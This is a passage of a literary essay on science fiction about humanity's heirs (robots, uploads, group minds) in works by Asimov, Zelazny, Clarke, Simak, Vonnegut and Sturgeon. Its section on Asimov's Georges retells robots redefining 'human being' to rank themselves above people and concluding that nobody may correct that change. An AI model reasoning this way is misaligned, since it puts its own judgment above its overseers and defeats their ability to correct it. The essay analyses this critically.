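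Zelazny treats this as a happy ending, and it more or less is one. Six months later Frost has learned to walk and talk, and he ends the old feud by giving Solcom one hemisphere and Divcom the other. He is lonely as the only human on the rebuilt Earth, so he offers Beta a pair of hands and the chance to become the second.

### How two robots became human beings

In Asimov's *...That Thou Art Mindful of Him* (1974, reprinted in *The Complete Robot*), the term "human being" causes trouble for robots that obey the Three Laws of Robotics. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Under the Second, it must obey human beings, except where that would break the First Law. Under the Third, it must protect itself, except where that would break either of the others.

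For two centuries nobody had to define human beings. In the preceding story in the volume, the roboticist Susan Calvin explains that robots make no distinctions among people, so a truck driver counts for as much as a scientist. Most robots also worked in space, where experts gave the orders. To sell robots on Earth, U. S. Robots must make them able to cope with orders from children, criminals and well-meaning fools. Its director of research, Keith Harriman, develops a series of robots that learn to weigh a person's intelligence, maturity and responsibility before obeying. The public promptly objects that a robot has no right to call anybody inferior.

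With the company close to ruin, Harriman secretly asks the newest of these robots, George Ten, for a way out. George Ten asks for an earlier model, George Nine, to check his reasoning, because he has noticed that he finds his own ideas hard to abandon. They suggest robot birds, bees and worms, too simple and harmless to need the Laws. Harriman shows the government a five-inch bird that catches only fruit flies, and the demonstration is a triumph. The company agrees to build no more humanlike robots and puts the two Georges into storage on very low power. There they whisper to each other for a month and work out what their rules require of them.

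1. The rule: a robot must protect human beings and obey them.
2. The criterion: when people's orders conflict, a robot must obey the one most fit "by mind, character, and knowledge". Looks, size, shape and what a person is made of don't count.
3. The new membership: George Ten asks which reasoning individual, of all those George Nine has met, is the fittest. "You," says George Nine. His brain does contain a test for telling metal from flesh, but his need to disregard the body is stronger, so George Ten is a human being. George Ten finds the same of him.
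4. The reversed priority: where interests clash, the fittest human beings come first. Those are now the robots. The old kind may have obedience and protection only when this costs the new kind nothing.

Every word of the Laws is still in place at the end of this. Only the referent of "human being" has moved.

The derivation goes wrong between the second step and the third. Harriman wanted a way to rank people, but the Georges use it to decide who is a person. Criteria for ranking people don't make everything that meets them a person. George Nine makes this mistake when he says that, to choose whom to obey, he must first define "human being". It isn't a stupid mistake, because his brain holds a test that would have excluded him and a stronger drive to ignore that test. Nobody at U. S. Robots seems to have asked which would prevail.

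Counting robots as human wouldn't have hurt people much by itself. If the Laws had covered humans and robots equally, people would have kept nearly all their protection. The damage comes from also ranking those the Laws cover, because the robots conclude that they belong at the top. Older robots that had to choose whom to harm went by numbers, so two Georges could never have outweighed the human race. They can under the ranking Harriman introduced to make robots safe on Earth.

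A century earlier, the same Laws had led giant computers called the Machines to give up power. After guiding the world through an ecological crisis, the Machines decided that people were coming to depend on them, that this was a harm, and that the First Law obliged them to shut themselves down. The Machines knew who the human beings were, whereas the Georges conclude from the same three Laws that they and their kind must dominate.

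The Georges also conclude that nobody may correct the mistake. Sledge had to protect his directive against changes, but no one needed to add such protection here, because once the Georges count as the human beings who matter most, the Laws require them to defend the change. George Ten has been steering Harriman's robot animals toward that end from the start, but he is not rebelling against the Laws. The thought of a robot without them leaves George Nine barely able to move. In *The Complete Robot*, Asimov introduces the story as one about robots as a menace, and adds that he kept strictly to the Three Laws.

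The title comes from a psalm. Early on, Harriman tries to explain the difficulty about orders and asks George Ten, "What is man, that thou art mindful of him?" George hesitates, and Harriman hurriedly tells him it's only a quotation and doesn't matter.

### Does caring need a human body?

The Georges decide that having a human body has nothing to do with being human. Zelazny's plot depends on the opposite view. Mordel argues that human feelings start from bodily sensations such as heat and heaviness, and that these feelings give rise to others, until people care about things far removed from the original sensations. In this view, a machine that only measures has no sensations to start from, so neither more books nor better instruments can give it human feelings.

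This has some merit. Reading about cold doesn't make anyone shiver, and a being that had never been hungry or in danger might well miss the point of much of what people do.

But the best objection comes from Zelazny's own ending. Frost spends only five minutes as a man, and in that time he expresses nothing but fear. He despairs only after he returns to his sealed circuits. It is as a forty-foot box that he decides nothing matters and pleads for pity, and the Ore-Crusher obeys him in that form. By the story's own tests, then, a machine can have the feelings that make a man.

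A defender of Mordel can fairly say that Frost needed the body first, since he despairs over something he learned in a human body, but this concedes most of the claim. If the memory of five minutes in a body is enough, somebody could presumably copy it into another machine, or build a machine that already had it, and no further bodies would be necessary. Mordel had told Frost that all the data in the universe would not make him a man, but a memory stored in molecular circuits looks very much like data.

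Frost also seems to care about things before he has a body. He explores the Arctic because he wants to, keeps up his hobby for centuries, and works out what the empty house was for when Solcom can't. Zelazny allows for another explanation: Solcom was temporarily mad on the day it made Frost, and gave him an unexplained urge to work at full capacity. That urge could explain the whole quest, but many human careers could be explained in a similar way.

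A being may well need human-like nerves to have some feelings, such as feeling cold as people do, but it probably needs much less to care whether people are cold. A vet can care about a horse's pain without having been a horse, although both have nerves, and nobody in these stories finds out how much that matters.

One of Asimov's characters answers Mordel more bluntly. In *The Bicentennial Man*, also in *The Complete Robot*, a robot named Andrew wants to buy his freedom, and his owner says that a robot doesn't know what freedom is. The owner's daughter replies that she can't tell what Andrew feels, but she can't tell what her father feels either. She says that Andrew reacts to abstract ideas much as the two of them do, and that she doesn't see what more anyone could ask of him.

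One test of the reactions is whether they last when they require sacrifice. Andrew offers nearly everything he has for his freedom, which no Law requires of him. The humanoids also make an excellent first impression. Williamson gives them soft voices and a permanent look of "slightly surprised solicitude", which they keep even when Underhill asks for a doorknob.

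## Heirs that keep memories but give up the body

Frost believed that he was a man only after he entered a human body. Other writers instead moved people out of their bodies and into energy, a computer or some stranger kind of flesh, with their memories more or less intact. If people are mainly what they remember, they should lose little in the move.

But "memory" can mean a record, a recollection or a concern. Suppose a woman fed the birds every winter until she died. Her diary lists the date and price of each bag of seed, a *record* that anybody who buys the house can read. Her son has a *recollection* of her standing at the window, which he feels as part of his own past, and his throat tightens. Her granddaughter puts out seed whenever it snows, which shows a *concern*, something that still leads a person to act. The son may never buy any seed, while the granddaughter may feed the birds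 despite being too young to remember her grandmother.

Del Rey's Jorgen made his robots forget humanity and trusted them to go on hoping. He was relying on their concerns to survive the loss of their memories. It is less obvious that an heir that keeps its memories will also keep its concerns.

### A head with labels on it

In Asimov's *Eyes Do More Than See* (1965), people gave up their bodies about a trillion years ago and now live among the galaxies as patterns of energy. They hold art contests, though one of them, Brock, doubts that anyone can think of a new variation after two hundred billion years. Brock's friend Ames plans to work in matter, which nobody uses any more, and model what people used to look like. Brock finds this repulsive but agrees to watch.

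Ames scrapes atoms together from cubic light-years of nearly empty space and forms an egg-shaped lump. He remembers what it was called, and the word HEAD appears on the front. Brock hesitantly recalls something in the middle, so he adds a NOSE, then a LEFT EYE and a RIGHT EYE. He is delighted at how the words come back, but he can't remember where to put the ears. (Tearle, in *A Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'Eyes Do More Than See'*, explains why. *Playboy* had asked several writers for stories about a photograph of a clay head without ears. The editor asked Asimov for more emotion, and then rejected the story a second time.)

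Up to this point, Ames has made a record of a human head that is good apart from the ears. Then Brock tells him that the outside should be smooth and warm, not rough and cold, and that the lips "were soft on mine." She has remembered that she was once a woman and loved someone. She roughly adds moisture to the eyes to represent tears, then flees. Ames remembers that he was a man, splits the head in two with the force of the memory, and goes after her.

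Ames could have made labels out of everything Brock says, such as WARM for a cheek, but Brock remembers the warmth as something that happened to her. The memory only hurts, because it reminds her of what she has lost without restoring it. She has no lips and nobody to kiss. All she can think to do is make a lump of matter cry on her behalf.

Asimov's two beings can pick atoms out of intergalactic space, so they might be able to build human bodies and live in them. Neither considers it, and Asimov doesn't explain whether it would be impossible or whether they are too upset to try.

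When Ames and Brock became energy, they lost the kind of love that needed a face, but they kept other emotions. Within a couple of pages, Ames is excited, nervous and sorry, and Brock is disgusted and then heartbroken. Tearle goes too far in thinking that they gave up the ability to feel emotions. Their loss is easier to overlook than the loss of all feeling would be, because they still have friends, hobbies and strong opinions about art, and they have overlooked it for most of a trillion years.

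### The question that outlasted everyone

In *The Last Question*, Asimov put people's minds into a computer. The story begins in 2061, when two slightly drunk technicians bet five dollars on whether anyone can stop the universe from running down. They ask the computer Multivac, which replies that it has insufficient data. People put the question to Multivac's successors for the next ten trillion years and get the same answer.

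They have different reasons for asking. A father asks because his small daughters are crying at the thought of the stars going out. An official asks more or less on impulse, while worrying that people will fill the galaxy within five years. Zee Prime, a mind that roams space while its body lies preserved on a planet, has just learned that humanity's first sun is dead, and doesn't want to die himself, even billions of years from now. The technicians asked whether mankind would be able to restore the sun. Later versions of the question soon leave out mankind, which eventually disappears from the universe.

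In Asimov's "The Last Question," human minds eventually blend into a single mind called Man. As the last stars fade, Man fuses with a computer called AC, one body at a time. Each body loses its mental identity in a way that Asimov describes as "somehow not a loss but a gain."

Asimov doesn't say who gains when human minds merge with AC. If a mind has stopped being anyone in particular, nobody is left to be better off. AC may gain, but so does a library when a scholar dies and leaves it his books. Calling the merger a gain assumes that a mind consists of contents that can be pooled, and that its being somebody's mind adds nothing. Earlier computers in the series go through much the same thing, each merging its data and individuality into the successor it has designed, and Asimov doesn't call that a gain.

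His best defence is that little was left to lose, because Man's minds had been merging for ages and were already indistinguishable. But they reached that condition in steps, first leaving their bodies and then merging, and those who welcomed each step had already taken the one before it. The two technicians in 2061 might have had an opinion of the whole change, but they died long before it took place.

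The ending also makes the gain look doubtful. When AC works out how to reverse entropy, there is no man left to tell. This suggests that the minds fused with AC did not fully survive, since they would otherwise have learned the answer when it did. But Asimov may mean only that nobody is left outside AC, and that the minds inside don't need to be told.

It is also hard to tell whether AC has inherited anyone's concerns. Man asked it to keep working on the problem, and it promised that it would. It now exists only for that question and can't let go of consciousness until it has the answer. In this it seems similar to Zelazny's Solcom, which also keeps doing its job after everyone who wanted it done has gone.

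On the other hand, AC does more than find the answer. Knowing how to reverse entropy would have been enough to settle the bet, but AC goes ahead and reverses it, with the words "LET THERE BE LIGHT!" This grants the little girls' wish for somebody to turn the stars on again. Yet the only motive Asimov supplies is that no one is left to tell, so AC has to answer by demonstration. On that account, AC relights the universe to finish its report, and may never have shared the human wish it fulfills.

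### A city of people who remember everything

In Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), people remain separate individuals and live in Diaspar, a sealed and everlasting city. *The Unity of Childhood's End* (Huntington, 1974) describes how they return to the memory banks of a Central Computer for a few thousand years at a time and step out fully grown, able to remember all their earlier lives. The city gives them every pleasure they can imagine, and everyone is happy except a young man named Alvin.

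Alvin is the only one who wants to know what is outside Diaspar, because the others have lost the curiosity that Clarke calls "once Man's greatest gift". The computer doesn't stop them from finding out. As Huntington points out, it never obstructs Alvin, and it even helps him once he learns how to use it. So Diaspar has excellent records and its people remember many past lives, but only Alvin does anything with this knowledge.

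In Clarke's *The City and the Stars*, Alvin is also the only person in the city with no earlier lives to remember. The others have lived there over and over and already know what they will find, though Clarke doesn't claim that memory destroys curiosity. Before they return to the memory banks, they also delete the memories they don't want to keep, which could easily include awkward questions.

Huntington finds two explanations for the loss in the novel. One is success, since curiosity built a perfect city where it was no longer needed. The other is fear. Long ago, some people had the chance to leave the galaxy with a far superior being, but they refused and built Diaspar to hide in. Fear seems the better explanation, because if comfort alone had kept the citizens inside, someone would have wandered out in all that time. Clarke finally blames the founders. This makes Diaspar another case of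 selective inheritance, because the founders preserved everything about themselves except the trait that frightened them.

In Campbell's *Twilight*, Kenlin responds to a similar loss by ordering a machine capable of curiosity. That wouldn't help in Clarke's Diaspar, where the machine works properly. Clarke calls the citizens sick and insane, a harsh judgment of people who enjoy their lives and would certainly say they were fine. Two other writers imagined people who were just as pleased with what they had become, and seem to have been more inclined to believe them.

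### A man and a dog on Jupiter

In *Desertion*, Simak (1944) describes a research station on Jupiter, where the pressure is fifteen thousand pounds per square inch and humans cannot walk outside. A converter turns people into Lopers, the most intelligent of the local animals. Four men have gone out as Lopers and not come back. Kent Fowler, who runs the station, sends a fifth, young Harold Allen, who doesn't return either. So Fowler goes himself and takes his old dog, Towser.

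Outside, Fowler and Towser find they can talk to each other. Fowler's mind is sharper, the world around him is beautiful, and he senses great truths just out of reach. He decides that human bodies must have been "poorly equipped for thinking." According to Buhlert in *Retro Review*, he pities the people still in the dome and couldn't bear to have his old body again. Towser won't go back either. "They would turn me back into a dog," he says, and Fowler answers that they would turn him back into a man. This explains what happened to the other five, but nobody in the dome hears about it.

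Fowler agreed to the change beforehand, but he didn't know what being a Loper was like, and he expected to come back. His agreement wasn't *prior endorsement*, which requires full knowledge. Towser never agreed to the change and went because Fowler did. The case for the change therefore rests entirely on *later endorsement*, the approval of two beings whose brains the converter has already rebuilt.

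Their approval has two possible explanations. Life as a Loper may really be better, and Fowler can now see that it is. Or the converter may have changed what he wants, so that he would have praised whatever he found outside. Suppose someone in the dome thinks the two equally likely and expects 95 Lopers in 100 to stay outside in either case. Then Fowler's staying outside leaves the odds even. It would be informative only if Lopers whose wants had been changed often came back. If only 19 in 100 of them stayed out, his staying would favour the first explanation by 95 to 19, or five to one. Nobody in the dome knows how many of them would stay out. The number of Lopers who stayed doesn't help much either, since all seven went through the same converter and are hardly independent witnesses.

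The great truths don't add much either, since people breathing laughing gas have felt very close to the secret of the universe and later found little of it in their notes. Fowler suspects that human beings never used all their reasoning power. Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell* compares this idea to the old myth that people use only a tenth of their brains.

Later endorsement can't always be worthless, though, or nobody could be glad of having grown up. A boy of six doesn't agree in advance to care less about toys and more about romance, but it would be silly to tell him at thirty that somebody had tampered with his values. Adults still complain about their schools and their parents, so their approval means something when they give it. The gunman in *With Folded Hands* had no complaints at all after the humanoids operated on him, so his contentment is weak evidence that the operation was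 good for him.

For the same reason, regret is usually better evidence than approval about whether a change was good. When Ames began sculpting a head, Brock had been content for ages to live without a body, and thought the old shape silly. Then she remembered a kiss. Her approval had depended on forgetting what she had given up, and it ended almost as soon as she remembered. If the change had reshaped her values to make her approve of it, she couldn't have grieved. Still, her regret isn't proof, because she remembers the pleasure of having a body and not the pain. If she had remembered a deathbed first, she might have been happy to return to the galaxies.

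We can test some of what Fowler and Towser say against what they wanted before they were converted. Towser was old and had fleas, and any dog would want to be rid of both troubles. The two are still friends, which suggests that the converter hasn't replaced all their concerns. But Fowler went out to learn what had happened to his men, and once he knows, he leaves his staff to think he was killed too. Anyone thinking of volunteering would want to know that a conscientious man behaved so poorly afterward.

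### Fowler comes home

In the sequel, *Paradise* (1946), Fowler does go back. After five years as a Loper, he becomes a man again to tell people what they are missing. His return is much better evidence than his refusal was, because he still recommends Jupiter when he has a human brain. He also evidently still cares about other people, since he returned for their sake to a body he dreaded. His testimony isn't perfect, because he still has his Loper memories, and anyone might speak well of a place where he was happy.

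He can't describe it, however. Sýkora (2021), in *Post-dog tales about human extinction*, explains how Simak gets around this. The mutant Joe, who kicked over the anthill, completes the unfinished work of a Martian philosopher named Juwain, mostly for fun. Anyone who learns Juwain's philosophy can sense how another person sees a thing and feels about it. Joe says this "won't necessarily make you agree" with the other person, but you have to recognise that his view is a real one.

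People on Earth therefore come about as close to prior endorsement as anyone in these stories, and far closer than the parents in Clarke's *Childhood's End*. They are still human when they choose, they can share Fowler's view from the inside, and they are free to refuse. Most of them go. But Fowler has already been through the converter twice, and he no longer cares much about his own work and plans. He can show them how good Jupiter feels, but it is harder for them to learn from him whether they will still care about their present work and plans once they get there.

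Tyler Webster, the chairman of the World Committee, worries about this. He expects the news to end the human race and considers killing Fowler before it spreads. Nobody has killed anyone for 125 years, and Webster decides not to be the first. Each person then chooses for themselves, and together their choices nearly empty the Earth, although nobody voted for that outcome.

Sýkora calls this a "hedonistic suicide" and relates it to the biochemist Ladislav Kováč's view that people chase pleasure so hard that most would choose a virtual world over the real one. Robert Nozick had argued the opposite in 1974, using an imaginary machine that could give its user any experience. He thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they were doing them. Jupiter isn't much like that machine, so this objection doesn't apply to the Lopers' life. Fowler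 really does run through the storm with his dog, and Towser really does talk to him.

Calling the move "suicide" also assumes that the people who set out for Jupiter never arrive. The SF Encyclopedia favors the opposite view when it describes them as escaping the "Arrested Development" of the human body, which is Fowler's opinion. Both descriptions assume an answer to the question that worries Webster.

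The editor John W. Campbell first rejected *Desertion*, and nobody knows why. Sýkora suspects he disliked the idea of people choosing to give up their humanity. That's possible, but Campbell eventually printed the story, and *Paradise* after it.

### Tried for desertion

In Kurt Vonnegut's *Unready to Wear* (*Galaxy*, April 1953), people can enter and leave bodies whenever they like. An absent-minded mathematician named Konigswasser discovers that a mind can step out of its body, and writes a book explaining how. Those who learn to do it call themselves amphibious. They don't get hungry or ill, and they keep handsome bodies in storage centres, where anyone can borrow one for a parade.

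The people who have stayed in their own bodies consider all this a betrayal. They leave out a gorgeous body as bait, catch the narrator's wife Madge when she tries it on, and put the couple on trial for desertion. The narrator argues that bodies are what make people scared, greedy and quarrelsome. He has never met an amphibious person who was bad company outside a body, or one who didn't turn a little sour on getting into one. (The couple escape by threatening to have their friends take over their captors and march them off a cliff. It's a bluff, and not a very nice one, but they are in bodies at the time.)

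Vonnegut's people move in and out of bodies all the time, so they have more experience of both conditions than Fowler, who crossed over and came back once. But the narrator's defence makes their testimony unreliable. If glands determine what people think while they are in a body, he can dismiss any complaint from an amphibious person in a borrowed body as an effect of the glands. His accusers can answer that somebody who never feels fear or hunger is bound to think well of a life without them. Each side can explain away whatever the other says, and nobody can settle the dispute from a neutral position, because everyone is either in a body or out of one.

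A blurb on OverDrive, the library lending service, describes it as "a horror story in the form of a parody", with "unspeakable loss" beneath the comedy. The narrator would be astonished by this reading and, by his own theory, would excuse it because the blurb's writer still has a body.

He admits that people his age never feel quite at home without a body. It hurt him when the others scrapped his old one, which was short and paunchy, instead of storing it. He still worries about the pay-toilet business he spent thirty years building. He knows this is silly, because nobody needs the money or the service any more, but every so often he borrows a body, goes back to his home town, and cleans and oils as much of the equipment as he can.

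## Heirs that give up separate selves

Vonnegut's amphibious people can leave their bodies but remain separate people. Other writers imagined heirs who also give up being separate people. They join a group mind that may hold everything they ever knew or felt but no longer contain any individuals.

### How far minds can join

Writers use the term "hive mind" loosely. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that it can mean any group of linked minds that dominates its individual members, a definition that covers some very different ways of living. Suppose three sisters inherit their mother's house and must decide whether to sell it.

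If the sisters *cooperate*, they talk it over, and any of them can vote no. Each knows only what the others choose to tell her, so the youngest can keep quiet about needing the money for a divorce.

With *shared thought*, each sister feels directly what the house means to the other two, and the divorce is no longer a secret. They may reach a decision that none of them would have reached alone. But they are still three separate people, and any of them can refuse to sign.

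After a *full merger*, the house has one owner, who remembers three childhoods there. This owner may feel torn about selling, as anyone might, but there are no longer other owners who could refuse.

A group mind needs at least shared thought. In *The Last Question*, minds go further and merge fully with AC. A writer can easily promise shared thought and deliver full merger, since both end loneliness.

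### What takes more than one person

A single mind can be curious, enjoy music and be free of pain, so a full merger need not end everything people care about, though some things they care about require at least two people.

Love of a particular person is the clearest case. The eldest sister loves the youngest and wouldn't accept a stranger with the same qualities in her place. The merged owner has all the youngest sister's memories and might be fond of itself, as people already can be, but it can't visit her, miss her or buy her a present.

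Consent requires someone who could have refused, privacy requires someone to keep things from, and disagreement requires a second person who still thinks the first is wrong.

One might object that these three are only precautions. People want privacy because neighbours gossip, and they insist on consent because others might use them. A merged mind has nobody to guard against, so it would not miss these things. The objection seems partly right about privacy. It is less convincing about disagreement, because a single mind can still be mistaken and would have nobody to point it out. It doesn't apply to love, since few people love their children to protect themselves.

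Consent to the merger also has to come beforehand. If a hundred people merge, the single mind that results may approve of the change, but this is the weakest kind of later endorsement, because anyone who might have regretted the change no longer exists to say so.

### The last children

Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) opens with the United States and the Soviet Union racing to put rockets on the moon. Enormous ships appear over the world's cities, and aliens called the Overlords take charge. Their supervisor, Karellen, governs through the Secretary-General of the United Nations and stays out of sight. The Overlords end war and poverty, and forbid people to travel to the stars. Fifty years later they show themselves, and they have horns, leathery wings and barbed tails. By then people are used to their rule and hardly mind their appearance.

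A comfortable and rather dull golden age follows. Some artists and thinkers set up an island colony, New Athens, to keep human creativity going. George and Jean Greggson move there with their family, and their small son Jeff begins to dream of other planets. Soon children everywhere are changing, but adults can't, because their minds have already set. Karellen compares the process to "crystals round the first nucleus in a saturated solution," a line Samuelson (1973) quotes in *Childhood's End*, an essay named after the novel.

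Karellen explains only now why the Overlords came. They serve the Overmind, a bodiless mind that has absorbed many species and, as far as they can tell, wants to grow. The Overlords can never join it, but it sends them as midwives to species that can.

Karellen moves the children to a continent of their own, partly because frightened adults, even their parents, might kill them. Nobody has any more children. The people of New Athens blow up their island and themselves. Goldman, in *Immortal Man and Mortal Overlord*, quotes Karellen telling the survivors that it might be kindest to destroy them like a "mortally wounded pet". He won't do it, and he hopes that humanity will die in peace, "knowing that it has not lived in vain."

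Jan Rodricks misses all this because he has stowed away on an Overlord ship, which flies so close to the speed of light that he ages only a few months. He returns some eighty years later as the last man on Earth, and the Overlords let him watch the children. biblio-excerptise's plot summary, *Childhood's End*, puts their number at about three hundred million. They are naked and filthy, and they move together in a dance that the Overlords have analysed endlessly without finding any meaning. Jan finds their faces "emptier than the faces of the dead", since even a corpse's face has some record of a life.

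The children then instantly destroy all the plants and animals around them. Candelaria's *The Overlord's Burden* points out that Clarke offers just one explanation: "Perhaps the presence of other minds disturbed them". The children later consume the planet, with Jan still on it, and go to join the Overmind. Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013) describes what leaves the Earth as "a single non-corporeal mental creature".

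The empty faces are weaker evidence of lost feeling than they seem. People use their faces largely to show others what they feel, and a single mind with three hundred million bodies has nobody to show, so it might still feel a great deal. The killing is much better evidence, because a mind that wipes out every other living thing for being a distraction plainly doesn't care about them. Before the change, Jeff Greggson had a dog that mourned for him while he lay lost in his dreams. Any affection he still had for it didn't stop him from helping to kill every dog on Earth.

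The parents have biological descendants, but they can't recognise anything of their own in the children, who show no sign of recognising their parents.

### Nobody's consent

No one in the novel is in a position to endorse the merger. The adults learn of it only after it has begun. The first children to change are too young to agree to it, and one is a baby. The merged mind never says whether it is glad.

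The converted Fowler could come home from Jupiter and recommend it. Huntington explains why nobody in *Childhood's End* could do the same. Plato's escaped prisoner can return to the cave and tell the others about the sun, but Clarke's higher state has nothing in common with the lower one, so nobody can carry news between them. The novel's title echoes St Paul, who put away childish things when he became a man. Unlike Clarke's transformed children, though, a man who has grown up still remembers his childhood and usually stays close to his family.

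The Overlords could have told people much earlier what was coming. In *Utopian Wasteland*, Cox-Strong calls the golden age "a holding pen" and contrasts it with Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* trilogy. In Liu's books, humanity learns that an alien fleet will arrive in about four hundred years, so people can prepare for the invasion and hope to survive it. Clarke's people have peace and plenty, but they spend their last decades planning for a future that the Overlords know will never come.

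In his defence, Karellen says that humanity was developing mental powers it couldn't control, and that without help it might have become "a malignant mentality" that poisoned other and greater minds. If he is right, ordinary human life was going to end anyway, and refusing the merger would have saved nobody. He could also argue that parents who knew the truth might have harmed their children. But only the Overlords vouch for any of this, and they have been dishonest before. As Samuelson points out, they first say that they came to stop humanity from destroying itself, then that the Overmind sent them to supervise the change, and then admit that they are also studying it for their own purposes.

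### The islands and the continent

To explain the change, an Overlord asks George Greggson to think of each mind as an island. The islands look separate but rise from the same bedrock, and if the ocean vanished they would form one continent. The Overlord admits they would then no longer be individual islands.

The image of a sea draining away makes the merger sound gentler than it is. Every hill and beach would stay where it was, and only the water between them would disappear, but very little of Jeff stays the same. Karellen's comparison to crystals fits the events better, because a dissolved substance has to give up its own arrangement to join a crystal. Samuelson still doubts that this comparison can describe what the children finally become.

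In the image of islands, the sea is also only an obstacle. But people use the distance between them, crossing it when they tell a friend a secret and keeping it when they would rather not. The Overlord's islands have no inhabitants who might value being separate. The image also leaves out the parents, who are islands that never become part of the continent.

### Does anything human survive?

Readers have long disagreed about the ending. Walton's husband has thought it a happy one since he was twelve, while Walton has found it horrifying for just as long (*Wow! Wait, What?*, 2012). Walton thinks Clarke meant it to be positive but could also see the horror in it.

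Huntington gives the most careful case for the hopeful reading. The Overmind, he says, "conserves the human spirit as it destroys it". He sets out the structure of the novel as a proportion:

Humans / Overlords = Overlords / Overmind

The Overlords relate to the Overmind as people relate to the Overlords. When the Overlords' ships arrive, a rocket scientist feels despair for the first time in his life, and by the end the Overlords have to resist the same despair.

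Jan guesses that the Overlords' minds are ten, or perhaps a hundred, times as powerful as men's. If humans count as 1 and Overlords as 10, the proportion makes the Overmind 100. But humans also turn into the Overmind, and on Huntington's reading the two are "spiritually the same". If humans and the Overmind both counted as 1, the Overlords would have to count as 1 as well, and they don't. Huntington calls this a logical inconsistency, but he thinks it helps the novel because it allows Clarke to show humanity rising far above itself and yet somehow coming home.

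The inconsistency goes away if the novel is comparing what people are, which counts as 1, with what they could become, which counts as 100. But then the whole case for survival depends on this potential, and nearly everything has the potential to become something else. James Davis Nicoll, commenting on Walton's essay, observed that the contents of his oven "have the potential to become part of me." The food would do far more as part of Nicoll, but nobody would say that he had conserved its spirit.

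To count the merger as a gain, Clarke has to assume that a more powerful mind is a better one, whatever it values, and that humanity can take credit for the Overmind's future because part of the Overmind was once human children. Huntington doesn't defend either assumption as a claim about real life. He asks whether the novel works as art, and he accepts Clarke's idea of progress as part of the story.

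Clarke's own view of merging is unclear. Most editions carry a note saying that the opinions in the book are not those of the author. Goldman traces the note to Clarke's worry that readers would think he had lost his faith in space travel, because Karellen declares that the stars are not for man. If so, the note doesn't show what he thought about merging.

Goldman believes that many readers would rather be Overlords. The Overlords are mortal and can never advance, but they are still individuals, and Jan reflects that "the pronoun 'I' had a meaning in their language." In Goldman's view, the children have become immortal but lost everything that made them human.

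Samuelson is harder on the book, arguing that Clarke has disguised a religious hope as science fiction. The Overmind is very like God, and the children enter its kingdom while the unbelieving adults die. He thinks the group mind and the earlier séance draw the reader away from serious speculation and toward "simple wish-fulfillment". He particularly dislikes how pride in being chosen makes up for the fear of extinction, which he calls a "revaluation of the inevitable as somehow 'good'".

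That criticism would apply even if the parents had approved, because their approval would mainly reflect their lack of choice. People who can't prevent something often sincerely decide that it was for the best.

Samuelson also complains that Clarke gives the reader only two possibilities, staying separate and lonely like the Overlords or dissolving into something like God. Theodore Sturgeon offered a third in a novel published the same year as Clarke's.

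### Who calls it progress?

Candelaria reads *Childhood's End* as a defence of British colonial rule. The novel appeared six years after India became independent, when many in Britain wondered whether India had been better off under the empire than it would have been alone. Karellen rules through an existing institution, as the British often ruled through local authorities. He speaks perfect English and calls himself a civil servant carrying out a colonial policy. Clarke's narrator compares thoughtful humans under the Overlords to an educated Indian under the Raj.

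In the novel, the answer to the British question is clearly yes, because the subject people would have perished without their rulers. Candelaria argues that Clarke portrays the Overlords as noble adults and humans as savage children, so that readers finish the book feeling sorry for the rulers.

This reading raises the question of who decided that joining the Overmind was an advance. The Overlords did, and they were acting on orders. A mother in New Athens might well have thought a living daughter better than a share in a cosmic mind, but her opinion didn't affect the policy. Calling a change progress requires a standard of what is better, and here that standard comes entirely from the side with the power to impose it.

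Candelaria's interpretation fits the beginning of the novel better than the end. Someone defending the empire would be unlikely to choose a story in which all the subjects die, their planet disappears, and their only heir horrifies the last man alive. Candelaria replies, in effect, that Clarke directs the horror at the children, which makes their guardians look kinder by comparison. But people usually hold guardians responsible for how their wards turn out. Cox-Strong instead criticises Candelaria for dwelling on the troubled consciences of the English when the colonised suffered far more. He adds that the Overlords were never benevolent, since they knew from the start how their rule would end.

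Readers in 2026 have applied the novel to AI. *What the Devil?*, from the Society for UAP Studies, compares the Overmind to the godlike AI some enthusiasts hope for. *A Comfortable Demise*, from RealClearBooks, treats the novel's golden age as a warning about letting machines do everything.

### A group that has to find a conscience

Sturgeon's *More Than Human* (1953) begins with Lone, a telepath who lives like an animal and whom everyone takes for an idiot. Matthews (2023) writes in *Hive and Distributed Mind* that his power awakens when he senses a young girl's mind. For a moment nothing separates them, and there is "no language to stumble over". Her father soon kills her, and Lone never forgets the contact.

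Lone later gathers a small band of gifted children. Janie can move things with her mind, the twins Bonnie and Beanie can vanish and reappear elsewhere, and Baby can work out almost anything but never grows up. Together they "blesh", Sturgeon's word for blending and meshing. Lone acts as the head, Baby as the brain, and the others as the limbs. They share thought but remain separate people, and Janie keeps her own temper throughout.

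Matthews suggests telling a real group mind from a collection of people by seeing whether it fails when someone removes or replaces a part. Sturgeon tries this by having Lone die and a boy named Gerry take over as head. The group keeps working, but its character changes greatly. Lone was slow and harmless, while Gerry is brilliant and resentful. Gerry commits murder, and when an engineer named Hip Barrows stumbles on a device the group has left behind, Gerry wrecks the engineer's mind to keep the secret.

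Gerry doesn't betray the group, and he often acts to protect it. But none of its members had a conscience to contribute, and sharing thoughts doesn't give them one. Most rules of conduct suit people who have to live with others like them, and as far as Gerry knows, his group is the only one of its kind.

The group gets its conscience from an outsider, Hip. Janie breaks with Gerry and nurses Hip back to health. When Hip has Gerry at his mercy, he spares him, and the forgiveness changes Gerry. Hip, who has no special powers, then joins the group and describes his part as that of "the prissy one who can't forget the rules". Older groups of the same kind reveal themselves to Gerry only after this. They have been waiting for him to acquire an ethic, and they tell him that they belong to humanity.

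In Sturgeon's *More Than Human*, the group gains a conscience only because Janie can disagree with Gerry, its head, and go behind his back. If the members had fully merged, they would all have shared Gerry's grudge, and nobody would have gone looking for Hip. Clarke's heir in *Childhood's End* has no member who can object in this way. Human values also continue in Sturgeon's heir, because Hip, an ordinary man, brings the group a concern for right and wrong that affects what it does from then on.

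But the group is an improvement on separate people only if Gerry keeps listening to Hip, which Sturgeon has to assume because Hip can't force him. A conscience that shares everybody's thoughts may also come to share their excuses, though Sturgeon is confident that it won't. In a passage that Matthews quotes, Gerry meets the minds of the older groups and finds "power which could not corrupt", but the reader has only his word for this.

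### Marrying Medusa

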